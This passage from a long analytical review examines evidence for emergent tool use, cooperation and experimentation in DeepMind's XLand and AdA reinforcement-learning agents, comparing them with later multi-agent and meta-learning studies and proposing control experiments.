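Another explanation, which credits the agent with more skill, is that it was throwing objects at the ledge to make a ramp. Agents of this generation could throw in a useful direction, so they might have been able to aim a slab. In a probe task called Stop Rolling, the agent has to keep a ball off the bottom floor of a slope without holding it. The fourth-generation agent lifted the ball and dropped it repeatedly, scoring briefly each time it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the ball up the slope and blocked its way down, often pinning it against a wall with its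 body and scoring for the rest of the episode.

Researchers could test between these explanations by recording the object and direction of every throw. An agent that is trying to make a ramp should throw towards the ledge more often than chance, and prefer slabs to spheres. An agent with a general habit of throwing things should throw in all directions and use whatever is nearest. Researchers could also put a ramp on the far side of the world, out of sight. If the agent stops throwing as soon as it sees the ramp, the throwing was a response to being stuck.

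DeepMind's post includes three clips of agents reaching the same pyramid in different ways, two of which involve lifting a purple cube. The variation makes a memorised sequence of movements unlikely. It also fits the habit better than the plan, because a method that depends on where objects happen to land should vary between episodes, whereas an agent that knew how to make a ramp would have less reason to vary its approach.

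### Landing, freezing and climbing

The landing was probably an accident, since nothing in the published account suggests the agent was aiming. The agent seems to have been more selective about what it froze and climbed. It had thrown several objects, and it froze the one that could serve as a ramp.

The agent plausibly climbed in response to the ramp. Its value estimate had just jumped, the slab and the pyramid were in front of it, and it went straight up. Agents had also climbed ramps throughout training.

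It is harder to judge whether the agent froze the slab because it recognised a possible ramp. If it did, its value estimate should have started to rise when the slab came to rest, but Stooke and colleagues describe a rise that came a moment after the freeze. The delay does not rule out recognition, because a loose slab might slide away under the agent and is worth less than a fixed one. But the agent may also have frozen the slab for another reason and only then recognised that it could serve as a ramp.

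The less often the agent freezes objects, the stronger the evidence that freezing this slab took judgement. An agent that uses its gadget on nearly every object it throws would have frozen the slab anyway, but one that rarely freezes anything would be very unlikely to do so by chance just after a slab landed against the ledge. Researchers could easily test for this in the simulator by restarting the episode hundreds of times from the moment the slab landed, leaving it against the ledge in half of the runs and laying it flat on the floor in the others. An agent that freezes selectively would freeze the leaning slab much more often.

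Some agents could have learned in training to freeze objects selectively for reasons unrelated to ramps. For example, freezing a pyramid that is on the right floor keeps it there, which can help when another player is trying to move it. The habit of freezing well-placed objects could then carry over to slabs, if the network could tell a good position from a bad one in a world unlike any it had trained in.

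The simplest explanation is that the agent moved objects around until a way up appeared, and then took it. This doesn't require the agent to have imagined the ramp beforehand, but it did have to recognise the slab as a ramp from a low-resolution image and act before the opportunity disappeared. An agent that had learned only to follow ramp tiles might have walked past the slab and kept searching.

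### Chasms and second ramps

The same agents failed when they had to build a ramp across a chasm to reach an object they needed on the far side. Stooke and colleagues report that the agents fell into the chasm, which had no way out.

They suggest that the agents assume they cannot get trapped. Training would certainly have encouraged this, because it contained no inescapable pits. At worst, stepping off a ledge wasted a little time, and it was often the quickest way down.

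At the foot of a ledge, an agent can throw objects around until a route appears, because a bad throw wastes only a few seconds. At a chasm, it has to build a bridge before crossing, and one mistake ends the attempt. An agent that could predict the fall would have had a reason to stop at the edge and look for something to lay across the gap.

But the agent may have failed only because it had never learned that pits are dangerous, even if it knew how to bridge a gap. To test this, researchers could put an invisible barrier along the edge that keeps the agent out of the chasm but lets objects through. If the agent then threw a slab across and walked over it, the original failure would have had little to do with ramps. Alternatively, they could train agents in a few worlds with inescapable pits and no building material, then test them again on the original task.

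The agents also failed when the target was several floors up and each floor needed its own ramp. Luck explains this fairly well. If an agent has a one in five chance of getting a usable ramp before time runs out, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting two is one in 25, and of getting three, one in 125. The true odds would be worse, because each ramp leaves less time for the next.

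Skill at building ramps might not have been enough either. After an agent climbs the first ramp, everything it could build with may be on the floor below. It would have to carry a slab up with it, or go back for one, before there was any sign that it needed a second ramp. The agents failed this task, which tests planning as well as ramp-building.

The final agent overcame some of its limits with further training. Stooke and colleagues trained it for another 100 million steps, or about half an hour, on each of the selected probe tasks. Its average score rose from 39 per cent of the maximum to 77 per cent. New agents given the same training averaged 9 per cent and scored nothing on most of the tasks.

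This is a much bigger head start than the hide-and-seek agents had on their new tasks. One reason may be that DeepMind's agents received a goal as part of their input and switched between goals throughout training. OpenAI's agents had played only one game, and the researchers reset their final layer before the tests. But these averages mix many kinds of task, so they are poor evidence about tool use.

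### Once or often?

Neither the paper nor DeepMind's post gives a success rate for ramp-building. The appendix's list of probe tasks shows only whether the agent ever scored on each task, and its entries for tool use conflict with the other evidence.

| Probe task | What the agent had to do | Ever scored, according to the list | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Use Climb 1 | Use objects to reach a target on a higher floor | No | The slab episode and DeepMind's clips show agents reaching a target like this |
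| Tool Use Gap 1 | Reach an object on the other side of a gap | Yes | The paper describes agents falling into the chasm and never scoring |
| Tool Use Gap 2 | Cross a wider gap | No | The same description of agents falling in |

A forum post, *Did they or didn't they learn tool use*, drew attention to the first of these conflicts. It called ramp-building the most impressive of DeepMind's results and asked whether the evidence was cherry-picked. It also considered whether the conflict came from a typo, because a chart in DeepMind's announcement appears to show a score above zero for tool use. After a discussion of the failures, the post's best guess was that the agent sometimes builds one ramp but fails when it needs several.

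That guess describes the agent's abilities well, but it explains the list only if Tool Use Climb 1 needed more than one ramp, and the description mentions a single higher floor. A simpler possibility is that someone swapped the results for Tool Use Climb 1 and Tool Use Gap 1, which are adjacent in the list. Swapping them back would resolve both conflicts, because the agent would then have scored on the climbing task and on neither gap task, as the main text describes.

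Even if the list is correct, a "yes" for Tool Use Gap 1 means very little, because the agent needed to score on only one step out of 900 in one episode. On a narrow gap, it might have done that by coming within a metre of the object on its way down. A "yes" for the climbing task also wouldn't show how often the agent succeeded.

Nearly two minutes of the accompanying video show ramp-building. Stooke and colleagues state that every result in the video comes from the same agent, so they didn't collect the successes from many agents that each built a ramp once. But they could still have chosen that agent's best episodes. If it succeeded once in every 100 attempts, finding three successes would take about 300 episodes on average. During training, a single agent got through 50,000 steps a second, enough for 300 full episodes in less than six seconds.

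For the same reason, the clips would look no different if the agent succeeded nine times out of ten. They show that the agent can use an improvised ramp, and several clips are better evidence of that than one. But without the number of attempts, we can infer almost nothing from them about its success rate.

DeepMind describes "glimpses of tool use", which is more cautious than the paper's list of emergent behaviours. Its chart covers tool use at three points in the last generation's training, after 1 billion, 38 billion and 152 billion steps. But an average score doesn't show how often the agent succeeded. An average of 60 points could mean that it scored 600 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the rest, or 60 every time.

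A useful count would record separately how often an object landed in a usable position, how often the agent froze it there, and how often the agent then climbed it. If usable landings were rare but the agent nearly always used them, it would be good at recognising ramps but poor at making them. A thousand attempts would measure the overall success rate to within about three percentage points. Stooke and colleagues ran that many episodes for every pair of agents when they studied how agents treat one another.

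## XLand: cooperation and avoiding conflict

As XLand agents trained for longer, they cooperated more with copies of themselves and more often left a disputed object to the other player. Stooke and colleagues found both trends by making an agent play against its own earlier versions. The agents may not have learned to take other players into account, because simpler habits and the scoring of the games could produce much the same results.

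### An agent against its earlier selves

Stooke and colleagues saved 13 checkpoints of their fifth-generation agent, one every 10 billion training steps. In three games, they paired each checkpoint with every other checkpoint and with a copy of itself. The two players can have different goals, so each order counts separately, which gives $13^2 = 169$ pairings. Each pairing played 1,000 episodes.

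In hide-and-seek and a version of Chicken, each of those episodes took place in a different world. The main text describes the third game, on avoiding conflict, in the same way, but the appendix gives a single world for all 1,000 episodes. The results of that game may therefore depend on that world's layout.

The checkpoints had never trained against one another. During training, the agent met only players from earlier generations and players that stood still or acted at random. So any pattern in how two checkpoints treat each other must come from habits learned in other games. Each agent sees its own goal but not the other player's, and it isn't told when it is facing a copy of itself, so it can respond only to what it sees the other player do.

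All 13 checkpoints belong to the history of one agent, so the match-ups can't show whether another training run would produce the same habits.

### Hide-and-seek without an arms race

In XLand's version of hide-and-seek, later checkpoints were better in both roles and showed no sign of forgetting how to beat earlier ones.

Stooke and colleagues also calculated the Nash equilibrium, in which each role has a mix of checkpoints and neither side could do better by changing only its own mix. Early on, the hiders' mix kept moving to the newest checkpoint while the seekers' stayed at checkpoint 1. Then the seekers' mix advanced while the hiders' did not change, and the two sides alternated like this several more times.

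This resembles the alternating strategies in OpenAI's game, but the XLand checkpoints could not have driven one another's progress, and hide-and-seek was not among their training games. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent learned the relevant skills in other games, such as those where it had to see a player who was pursuing a different goal.

Two skills that improve at uneven rates would be enough to produce the alternation. Small differences in performance can also have a large effect on the equilibrium. If checkpoint 1 keeps a hider in view 51 per cent of the time and the newest seeker does so 50 per cent of the time, the equilibrium may put all its weight on checkpoint 1. Chance can shift an average over 1,000 episodes by about a percentage point, so some of the swaps may be noise.

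### The game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each does best by driving straight while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, they crash. Stooke and colleagues turned this into an XLand goal with three alternatives and gave the same goal to both players.

One alternative counts as cooperating. It requires that the other player can see the yellow pyramid, that the yellow cube and yellow sphere are in view of each other, and that the black and purple pyramids are not in view of each other. The other two count as dominating. They require that the player sees the yellow pyramid while the other player does not, and that either the black cube and sphere or the purple cube and sphere are in view of each other. The two players can't both dominate at once, because each would have to see the pyramid while the other didn't.

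| Player A | Player B | Intended payoffs (A, B) | Actual reward per step (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperates | Dominates | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Dominates | Cooperates | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Dominates | Dominates | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The intended payoffs differ from the actual rewards because the 2 counts both ways of dominating, while an XLand goal gives a reward of at most 1 per step, even when several of its alternatives hold. This removes most of the incentive to dominate. Suppose the other player dominates with probability $q$ and otherwise cooperates. Under the intended payoffs, cooperating is worth 1 and dominating is worth $2(1-q)$, so dominating is better whenever $q$ is below one half. Under the actual rewards, dominating is worth only $1-q$, which is never more than cooperating. Having two ways to dominate may make it easier to find one, but an agent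 that already knows how to dominate and how to cooperate loses no expected reward by cooperating.

Later checkpoints cooperated more with copies of themselves, but also dominated the earliest checkpoints more. DeepMind mentioned the cooperation but not the domination in its announcement, and cautioned that it is "difficult to pinpoint intentionality" in XLand.

Stooke and colleagues' explanation is that cooperation works only if both players are capable of it. An early checkpoint that wanders around the room won't keep the yellow pyramid in view for long, so a later agent paired with it has little chance to cooperate.

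The results may not reflect a choice by the later agent, because whether it can cooperate or dominate at any moment depends on where the other player is looking. If an early checkpoint has the pyramid in view 20 per cent of the time, its opponent can cooperate for at most 20 per cent of the episode and dominate for at most 80 per cent. Against a late checkpoint that has it in view 70 per cent of the time, those limits are 70 and 30 per cent. An agent that behaved identically against both would seem to dominate the first and cooperate with the second. Two late checkpoints that were both trying to dominate could end up cooperating, because both would be looking at the pyramid.

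Stooke and colleagues do not explain how they classified an episode as cooperative or dominating. If they went by which alternative the agent satisfied, the label partly reflects what its opponent did. The objects the agent moved would be better evidence of what it was trying to do. An agent trying to cooperate should bring the yellow cube and sphere into view of each other, while one trying to dominate should arrange the black or purple objects and block the other player's view of the pyramid.

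### Leaving the disputed sphere alone

In the conflict-avoidance game, the first player scores when either the purple or the yellow sphere is on the orange floor. The second scores only when the yellow sphere is on the grey floor. The first player can therefore avoid conflict by taking the purple sphere. Both players start equally far from the two spheres and can see the floors they need, so neither distance nor a need to explore favours one sphere.

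When paired with copies of themselves, later checkpoints chose the purple sphere more often, while their scores stayed roughly level. Early checkpoints did not avoid the conflict, and their scores fell as their opponents became better trained.

Since either sphere earns the same reward, conflict avoidance is the strongest candidate for a behaviour that its test task did not reward. But as with the hiders' last defence, the trend in the score doesn't show how much the habit helped, because the opponents were improving too. Suppose competing for the yellow sphere earns 300 points against an early checkpoint but only 100 against a late one, while the purple sphere earns 300 against either. An agent that moves from yellow to purple as its opponents improve will earn 300 points throughout, even though by the end it earns 200 more points an episode than it would by competing for yellow. The falling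 scores of the early checkpoints fit this account, though those checkpoints were probably also worse at most other things.

Researchers could measure the benefit directly by giving a late checkpoint only the goal of putting the yellow sphere on the orange floor and matching it against the same opponents. The difference between its return in that game and its return when it can choose either sphere would show how much it gains from being able to avoid the fight.

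The agents may also have chosen the purple sphere for reasons unrelated to the other player. The spheres were equally far away, but they differed in colour and position, and every episode used the same world. An agent that gradually came to favour purple objects, or objects on one side of that room, would show the same trend. Stooke and colleagues report no control that swapped the colours. If the other player needed the purple sphere instead and late checkpoints switched to yellow, a fixed preference could not explain the result.

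Even a real response to the other player could be a habit from training. The agent's network estimates the value of each alternative in its goal separately and is built to favour the most promising one. In one case study, an agent set out to put a black pyramid on an orange floor, then saw a yellow sphere and took the pyramid there instead, because its goal also allowed that. The same process could explain the conflict-avoidance result without the agent recognising a conflict. When another player takes the yellow sphere, the value of the yellow alternative falls and the agent switches to the purple one.

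Stooke and colleagues describe a game in which this habit would be useful. Two players can each score by holding either a purple or a yellow sphere. If one quickly runs off with the purple sphere, the other may do best to ignore it and fetch the yellow one. An agent that learned this in training would probably behave similarly in the test, whether or not doing so increased its reward there.

### Did training reward cooperation?

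In some XLand games, both players have the same goal, such as bringing a yellow pyramid and a yellow sphere together. Anything either player does to help raises both scores. Stooke and colleagues measure how cooperative a game is by taking all the situations that reward at least one player and finding the fraction that reward everyone. The measure is 1 for a game with identical goals and 0 for hide-and-seek.

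By this measure, the conflict-avoidance game scores 0.2. The purple sphere can be on the orange floor or not, and the yellow sphere can be on the orange floor, on the grey floor or elsewhere. Five of the six combinations reward at least one player, but only one rewards both, with the purple sphere on the orange floor and the yellow sphere on the grey floor. An agent that has often earned reward by leaving a partner's work undisturbed has good reason to settle on that combination.

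From the third generation onwards, however, the task generator chose stronger co-players and more competitive games. This makes it less likely that agents cooperated more just because they played more games with shared goals. But strong opponents could have taught them to avoid pointless fights, since struggling over a sphere with an equally skilled player takes time that an agent could spend scoring.

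Agents could therefore earn reward by helping in some training games and by keeping out of the way in others. Nobody specified that they should cooperate with strong players and dominate weak ones, so that pattern is a better example of emergent behavior than cooperation in general, provided that it reflects how the agents behaved and not just how the Chicken game was scored.

### Leading a follower to a floor

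The agent never scored in Make Follow Easy, a probe task that required it to influence another player. The other player runs a policy that follows the agent around, and the agent scores whenever the follower is on a particular floor, so it only has to walk there and wait. The agent also failed a harder version with a smaller, higher floor, and a task called Sheep Herder, in which it had to make another player stand near certain objects.

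Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent lacked the theory of mind (an understanding of what others want or intend) needed to steer the follower. Because the agent could not see the follower's goal, it would have had to experiment with the follower's behaviour, as it sometimes did with objects.

The agent's failure to use a partner that followed it everywhere makes a social interpretation of the other two games less convincing. An agent can leave a disputed sphere alone just by reacting to what another player has already done, but to lead a follower it has to learn how its own movements change what the other player does next. Anyone who claims that the agent understood its partner in Chicken has to explain this failure.

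However, the agent may have failed because it had given up on this kind of goal. Putting an opponent on a chosen floor is usually impossible in XLand, even for a human player, so the task generator probably rejected most tasks that required it. The agent would then have had very little practice with such goals and little evidence that they were achievable.

After half an hour of further training on the task, the agent consistently led the follower to the floor. This shows that it could learn the behaviour quickly, but it might have learned only to walk to that floor and stay there while the follower came after it.

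Blocking the follower's path partway through an episode would help show what the agent had learned. If the agent goes back when the follower gets stuck, it is keeping track of its partner. If it waits on the floor regardless, it has probably learned a route. Researchers could also replace the follower with a player that runs away, so the agent would have to chase it towards the floor instead of leading it there.

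### Later experiments with varied partners

Later work supports the idea that varied training produces habits useful with unfamiliar partners, and suggests that varying the environment can help more than varying the partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a reward for the soups they deliver. Agents that played only with themselves, but in a very large number of kitchens, worked better with independently trained partners than agents that had practised with many partners in one kitchen. The agents trained in a single kitchen scored nothing in 100 new kitchens.

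The closest parallel to the disputed sphere comes from Jha and colleagues' experiment with 80 human players. The agents trained in many kitchens bumped into people least often and got out of their way better, even though this could reduce their reward. They scored lower than the best specialist agents, but people rated them as better partners. Jha and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned to avoid collisions as a general norm because it helps in most kitchens. XLand agents could have learned to leave disputed objects alone in the same way, since agents will sometimes carry a habit that raises reward on average into situations where it doesn't help.

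Training in varied environments does not always prepare agents to cooperate with new partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two players earn reward only if they go to the same one of two places and stay there. Agents that trained only with themselves, in many layouts, handled new layouts well but developed private conventions about where to go. With new partners in new layouts, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. XLand varied both partners and environments, which is the more promising kind of training.

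The agents trained by Zhang and colleagues also treated strong and weak partners differently. In one Overcooked kitchen, an agent with a well-trained partner tended to put its onion in the nearest pot, expecting the partner to add another. With a poorly trained partner, it more often put the onion in a different pot so that at least one soup would get made. A simple classifier using the agent's memory predicted better than chance whether the partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and the classifier's accuracy increased as the episode went on.

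This makes it more plausible that XLand agents recognised weak opponents in Chicken, because they too had trained with players of very different skill. But Stooke and colleagues did not test whether they did. They examined their agent's memory only for other facts, such as whether it was holding something or was in a rewarding situation.

In both Overcooked studies, the players share every reward, so a player always benefits from helping its partner. Cooperation is harder in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets more reward in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained self-interested agents to play this game for 100 rounds at a time. Half of their opponents were other learning agents, and the rest followed simple fixed strategies,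 such as usually cooperating after the other player had cooperated. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced and had to infer it from the moves.

Across ten seeds, the agents learned to cooperate. Without the fixed strategies, they ended up defecting against each other, and they did the same when told at the start which opponent they faced. Varied partners therefore helped only if agents had to learn about them during play.

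Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against the fixed strategies, and it learned to adapt to each opponent within an episode. They then froze it and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, exploiting its tendency to adapt so that it kept cooperating while receiving less than its share. When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating until both did.

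This supports only part of the XLand pattern. XLand agents also had varied, unlabelled partners, but those partners were frozen players from earlier generations. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents learned to exploit a frozen partner that could adapt, and these extortionate agents became cooperative only when both players were learning. By analogy, XLand agents might have learned to dominate weaker players, as they appeared to do in Chicken. The analogy does not explain why they cooperated with copies of themselves. A simpler possible explanation is that, under Chicken's actual rewards, an agent that could already do either lost nothing by cooperating.

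## AdA: experimentation measured across repeated trials

Two years after the first XLand results, DeepMind measured experimentation directly by letting an agent repeat a task and checking whether it improved. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) reported that the agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), did better with more attempts on over 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks. Luck can't explain improvement on so many tasks, but experimenting also led to higher reward during training, so it is less surprising that AdA learned to do it.

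### Hidden rules and repeated trials

The extended XLand adds production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and when the condition holds, both objects disappear and new ones take their place. An agent's goal might be to hold a black cube in a world that doesn't yet contain one, so it has to find out which objects will produce one.

A single-player training task has a chain of one to four rules leading to the goal, and up to ten objects that play no part in the chain. It also has dead-end rules, which can use up an object the agent needs and leave the task unsolvable. Bauer and colleagues included these to discourage agents from triggering every rule they could. The agent always knows its goal, but a task can hide whole rules, the objects in them or the conditions that trigger them.

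One play of a task, which Bauer and colleagues call a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then returns to its starting state, except that the agent may face a different direction. A training series has one to six trials, and the agent keeps its memory until the series ends and a new task begins.

### Why exploring first can pay

AdA learned by meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it gets good at adapting to new ones. After the agent plays a whole series of trials, the training algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to more reward at any later point in the series. If bringing two objects together in the first trial reveals a rule that earns reward in the second, the algorithm credits that action with part of the reward.

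Each new task has different rules, so memorising the last solution doesn't help. Trying something, remembering the result and using it helps on nearly every task. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, and the agent adapts only through its memory.

Suppose one of four closed rooms contains an object worth 100 points, and the object stays there for two trials. In each trial, the agent has time either to enter one room or to climb to a lookout where it can see into all four.

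| Strategy | Expected points, trial 1 | Expected points, trial 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random both times | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Guess, then use the result | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Go to the lookout, then to the right room | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In the second strategy, the agent returns to the same room if its first guess was right and otherwise picks one of the other three. The lookout beats both kinds of guessing, although it gives no reward itself. With only one trial, it would be a waste of time. Exploring is therefore instrumental here, and its value depends on how many trials are left.

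Discounting can remove this advantage. The original XLand agents used a discount factor of 0.99, and the shortest trials in AdA's training lasted 75 steps. With those values, points in the second trial count for 47 per cent as much as points in the first, so the lookout strategy is worth 47 points, while guessing and using the result is worth 48.5.

Another obstacle, which Norman and Clune (2023) identify in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, is that an agent early in training is bad at using what it finds out. If it goes to the right room only 40 per cent of the time after using the lookout, looking earns 40 points on average, compared with 50 for guessing at random. Training then discourages looking, so the agent never gets the practice it needs to make looking worthwhile.

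Norman and Clune demonstrated this with a set of slot machines, one of which always paid more than the average machine but less than the best. RL², the method that AdA's training builds on, earned 56 points. Choosing at random earned 5, and Thompson sampling, a standard strategy for such problems, earned 123. Their method earned 128 by training one policy only to explore and another only to use the results, then combining them. So training an agent to maximize reward across a whole series of trials does not guarantee that it will learn to explore.

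### Scores with more trials

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 30 probe tasks and on 1,000 generated tasks whose games and world layouts were not in its training. They scored only the last trial of each series, as a fraction of the maximum score that a version of AdA fine-tuned on those tasks could get. If AdA can use its experience from earlier trials, this fraction should rise as the series gets longer.

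AdA's scores rose when it had more trials, with the largest gain from one trial to two. They kept rising up to 13 trials, although no training series had more than six. AdA also did as well in single-trial tests as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempts worse.

The researchers compared AdA with 100 people on the 30 probe tasks. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks, then attempted each probe task in a single series of one, two, three, five or eight trials. This gave about 19 human results for each combination of task and series length. The median score rose with the number of trials for both people and AdA, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as people did.

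The comparison of absolute scores is less reliable. People complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, but they also saw a much sharper image than AdA did. The phrase "human timescale" describes only the test. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play at 7.5 steps a second.

### Experimenting or practising?

An agent that has already solved a task can still raise its score without experimenting, by taking a shorter route or handling objects more cleanly. Some of AdA's gains came from this kind of refinement.

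Four probe tasks called Same Signature test experimentation more directly. All four start with the same world, objects, goal and number of hidden rules, so the agent can tell them apart only by trying things. In one, the agent has to bring together two objects of the same colour. Another requires using three rules in sequence, and in a third, two of the three rules are dead ends.

A task called 3 Spheres Jumbled lets researchers calculate how often a good experimenter should succeed. Holding one of three spheres creates the goal object, and the agent has time to reach only one sphere per trial. An agent with no memory succeeds a third of the time in every trial. An agent that never repeats a failed choice succeeds a third of the time in the first trial, two thirds in the second and every time from the third onwards. A success curve between these two would show roughly how often an agent forgets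 or ignores a result.

Bauer and colleagues describe AdA's behaviour as "hypothesis-driven exploration", partly because of how it played a probe task called Wrong Pair Disappears. AdA tried different combinations until it found the solution or reached a dead end, then collected the right objects more efficiently in later trials. This shows that it used what it learned, but an agent that tried pairs at random and remembered only the successful one would also improve. Six objects make 15 possible pairs. If only one pair works, finding it takes an average of eight attempts without repeats, compared with 15 if pairs are chosen at random with repeats. Counting how often AdA repeated a failed pair would show how systematic it was.

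In at least one task, AdA didn't experiment systematically. It had to choose between a left and a right path to reach a yellow cube that was no longer in view. On the project's website, Bauer and colleagues report that AdA tended to take the left path trial after trial without earning any reward. After a person controlled it for one trial to show it the correct path, it reliably went right. AdA could remember and use the correct path, but its preference for either the left path or the black cube at the end of it had kept it from finding the correct one itself.

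AdA also showed no sign of giving up reward to learn more. It receives the number of remaining trials as an input, so it could have explored more in the first trial of a long series, as in the lookout example. But its first-trial scores were almost identical whether the series had one trial or eight. Bauer and colleagues say this may be the best policy for these tasks or a limitation of training, which counted reward from every trial and discounted later reward. Norman and Clune suspect that AdA has trouble giving up reward.

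In many of these tasks, the agent earned no reward until the goal object existed, so it lost little by trying another combination, apart from the risk of a dead end. AdA's results are good evidence that it could learn from such experiments, but they don't show whether it would experiment when that meant giving up reward.

### Memory, model size and the choice of tasks

How well AdA adapted depended heavily on how it stored its experience. A recurrent network, which compresses its past experience into a single summary, adapted poorly. Adding attention, which lets a network look back at particular moments, raised its performance most of the way to that of AdA's Transformer, a network built around attention.

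Increasing the memory from 600 to 4,200 steps also raised scores, especially in longer series. Scores on five trials kept improving when the memory grew beyond 1,800 steps, even though five trials last at most 1,500, so the extra memory must have helped in some way other than making room for more trials. Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials, while those trained on up to 24 kept improving for longer, especially with more memory.

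Larger networks also did better when Bauer and colleagues varied the Transformer from 6 million to 265 million parameters and kept the number of training steps the same. The benefit was greatest when the networks had more trials and on the tasks where AdA scored worst. When they held total compute constant instead, performance peaked at about 57 million parameters. Without an initial period of imitating a smaller trained agent, the largest network did worse than one less than a tenth of its size.

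Two methods of selecting training tasks worked much better than random selection. One, adapted from the original XLand, kept only tasks of suitable difficulty. The other kept returning to tasks where the agent's value estimates were still wrong in the last trial, and it worked better over long series of trials. As AdA improved, both methods chose tasks with more rules, which require more trial and error.

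A larger pool of tasks also helped. Larger networks seemed to need varied worlds. When every task took place in the same empty room, networks with more than 42 million Transformer parameters began to do worse, but in varied worlds scores kept improving with size up to at least 75 million. Most of these comparisons used one seed per setting. This is less of a weakness than in the hide-and-seek ablations, because a separate check with five seeds found that scores varied very little between seeds.

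### Tool use and teamwork

Bauer and colleagues list tool use among the abilities AdA showed, but AdA failed the probe task that tested tool use most directly. In Spacer Tool, the agent has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the agent has to push them with a third object. AdA could not do this, although people could, even after it watched a human demonstration through its own camera. It also failed Transform to Transport, where it has to turn a fragile object into something it can carry and then change it back.

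Such situations were extremely rare in training, which probably explains the failures. AdA did carry objects to other objects to change them, which arguably meets the 2011 definition of tool use. But the change came from a rule about which objects were near each other, so the agent did not need to understand how an object's shape or weight made it useful. AdA's results add very little to the evidence from the slab ramp.

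The evidence for teamwork is better. The researchers trained a separate agent on an equal mix of one-player and two-player tasks. Both players in the two-player tasks had the same goal, so reward always favoured helping. When given more trials, two copies of this agent playing together improved on almost 90 per cent of new two-player tasks.

To find out whether the copies divided the work, Bauer and colleagues chose 216 tasks that one player could solve alone. Two copies scored far higher than one copy paired with a player that acted at random. They interpret this as evidence of division of labour. But, as with the hiders' locked boxes, two capable players would do better even if they ignored each other. A random partner can also get in the way or trigger a dead end. Pairing the agent with a player that stood still would have avoided this problem.

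Tasks that one player cannot solve alone are more convincing evidence of cooperation. In Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly, two players separated by a wall must pass three objects over it in a particular order. Their scores rose with more trials, so they got better at the task together. The claim that they coordinated their movements and divided the work more efficiently rests mainly on selected trials, which Bauer and colleagues present as representative. The scores show that the two players could work together, but not that either adjusted its plans to what the other was doing.

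### Better evidence, less surprise

AdA provides much stronger evidence of experimentation than the film of the slab ramp, which shows that an agent succeeded at least once. AdA's scores include failures and cover tasks that nobody picked for their results. On the probe tasks, the scores are averages over 50 attempts for each combination of task and series length. AdA's films are also easier to interpret, because Bauer and colleagues posted full, unedited recordings, said that these showed common patterns and not what happened every time, and added videos of tasks that AdA could not solve.

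The designers built the need for experiments into the training that produced this evidence. They hid the rules, let memory carry over between trials, counted reward from later trials and added dead ends to punish careless attempts. Experimentation still counts as emergent because they didn't reward it directly or use shaping rewards, but anyone who understood the setup would have expected a successful agent to experiment. In the original XLand, agents played each task without any record of earlier attempts, so throwing objects around could help only within the same attempt.

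In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested which parts of this format an agent needs. They fine-tuned a small language model to choose among three slot machines, with no bonus for exploring. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect knowledge of the machines, the model scored 0.70 when the odds stayed the same for 30 rounds on average. When its memory was too short, it scored about zero. In a small grid world with a hidden goal, cutting the memory to a quarter reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.12.

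The model also scored about zero when the odds changed every round, but no strategy could have beaten chance there, so the result is weak evidence about exploration.

The model still explored the slot machines even when training ignored all reward from later rounds. Rentschler and Roberts think its choices varied when it was uncertain, which had much the same effect as deliberate exploration. In the grid world, however, ignoring later reward lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41. Some of what looks like exploring for future reward may come only from uncertainty, and the same could be true of AdA's first attempts.

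These results seem to conflict with Norman and Clune's, but the training data may explain the difference. Rentschler and Roberts trained their model on records of random actions, so its data included the results of exploration even when the model played badly. An agent that collects its own data can stop exploring too early to get those results.

### Open versions of XLand and later results

Outside researchers can't easily repeat the AdA experiment, because DeepMind has not released XLand and a full training run took about five weeks. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds XLand's system of goals and hidden rules in a flat grid world that runs at millions of steps a second. It includes sets of up to three million tasks, with dead ends and as many as 18 rules. The time limits are too short for an agent to try everything in each trial. The baseline agents left plenty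 of room for improvement, especially on new tasks. A flat grid has no slabs to lean against a ledge, so it can be used to test experimentation with rules but not physical tool use.

*XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024) records how agents in this grid world learned 28,876 tasks, from their early attempts to their final skill. The records are meant to train a new network to improve at a task without further changes to its parameters. Collecting them took 50,000 GPU hours. Networks trained on the data with two common methods adapted poorly to new tasks.

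Collecting the data showed how hard experimentation can be. On the hardest tasks, the basic learning algorithm never earned any reward, so Nikulin and colleagues first trained an agent on 65,000 tasks with the rules visible. The recorded histories therefore start from an agent that already knew a good deal about how such tasks work.

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) used tasks based on XLand-MiniGrid to study agents that practise on goals they set themselves. As in AdA's tests, each task restarts from the same state, so what an agent learns in one attempt remains useful in the next. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same grid world to test whether an extra training task helps an agent learn from less experience.

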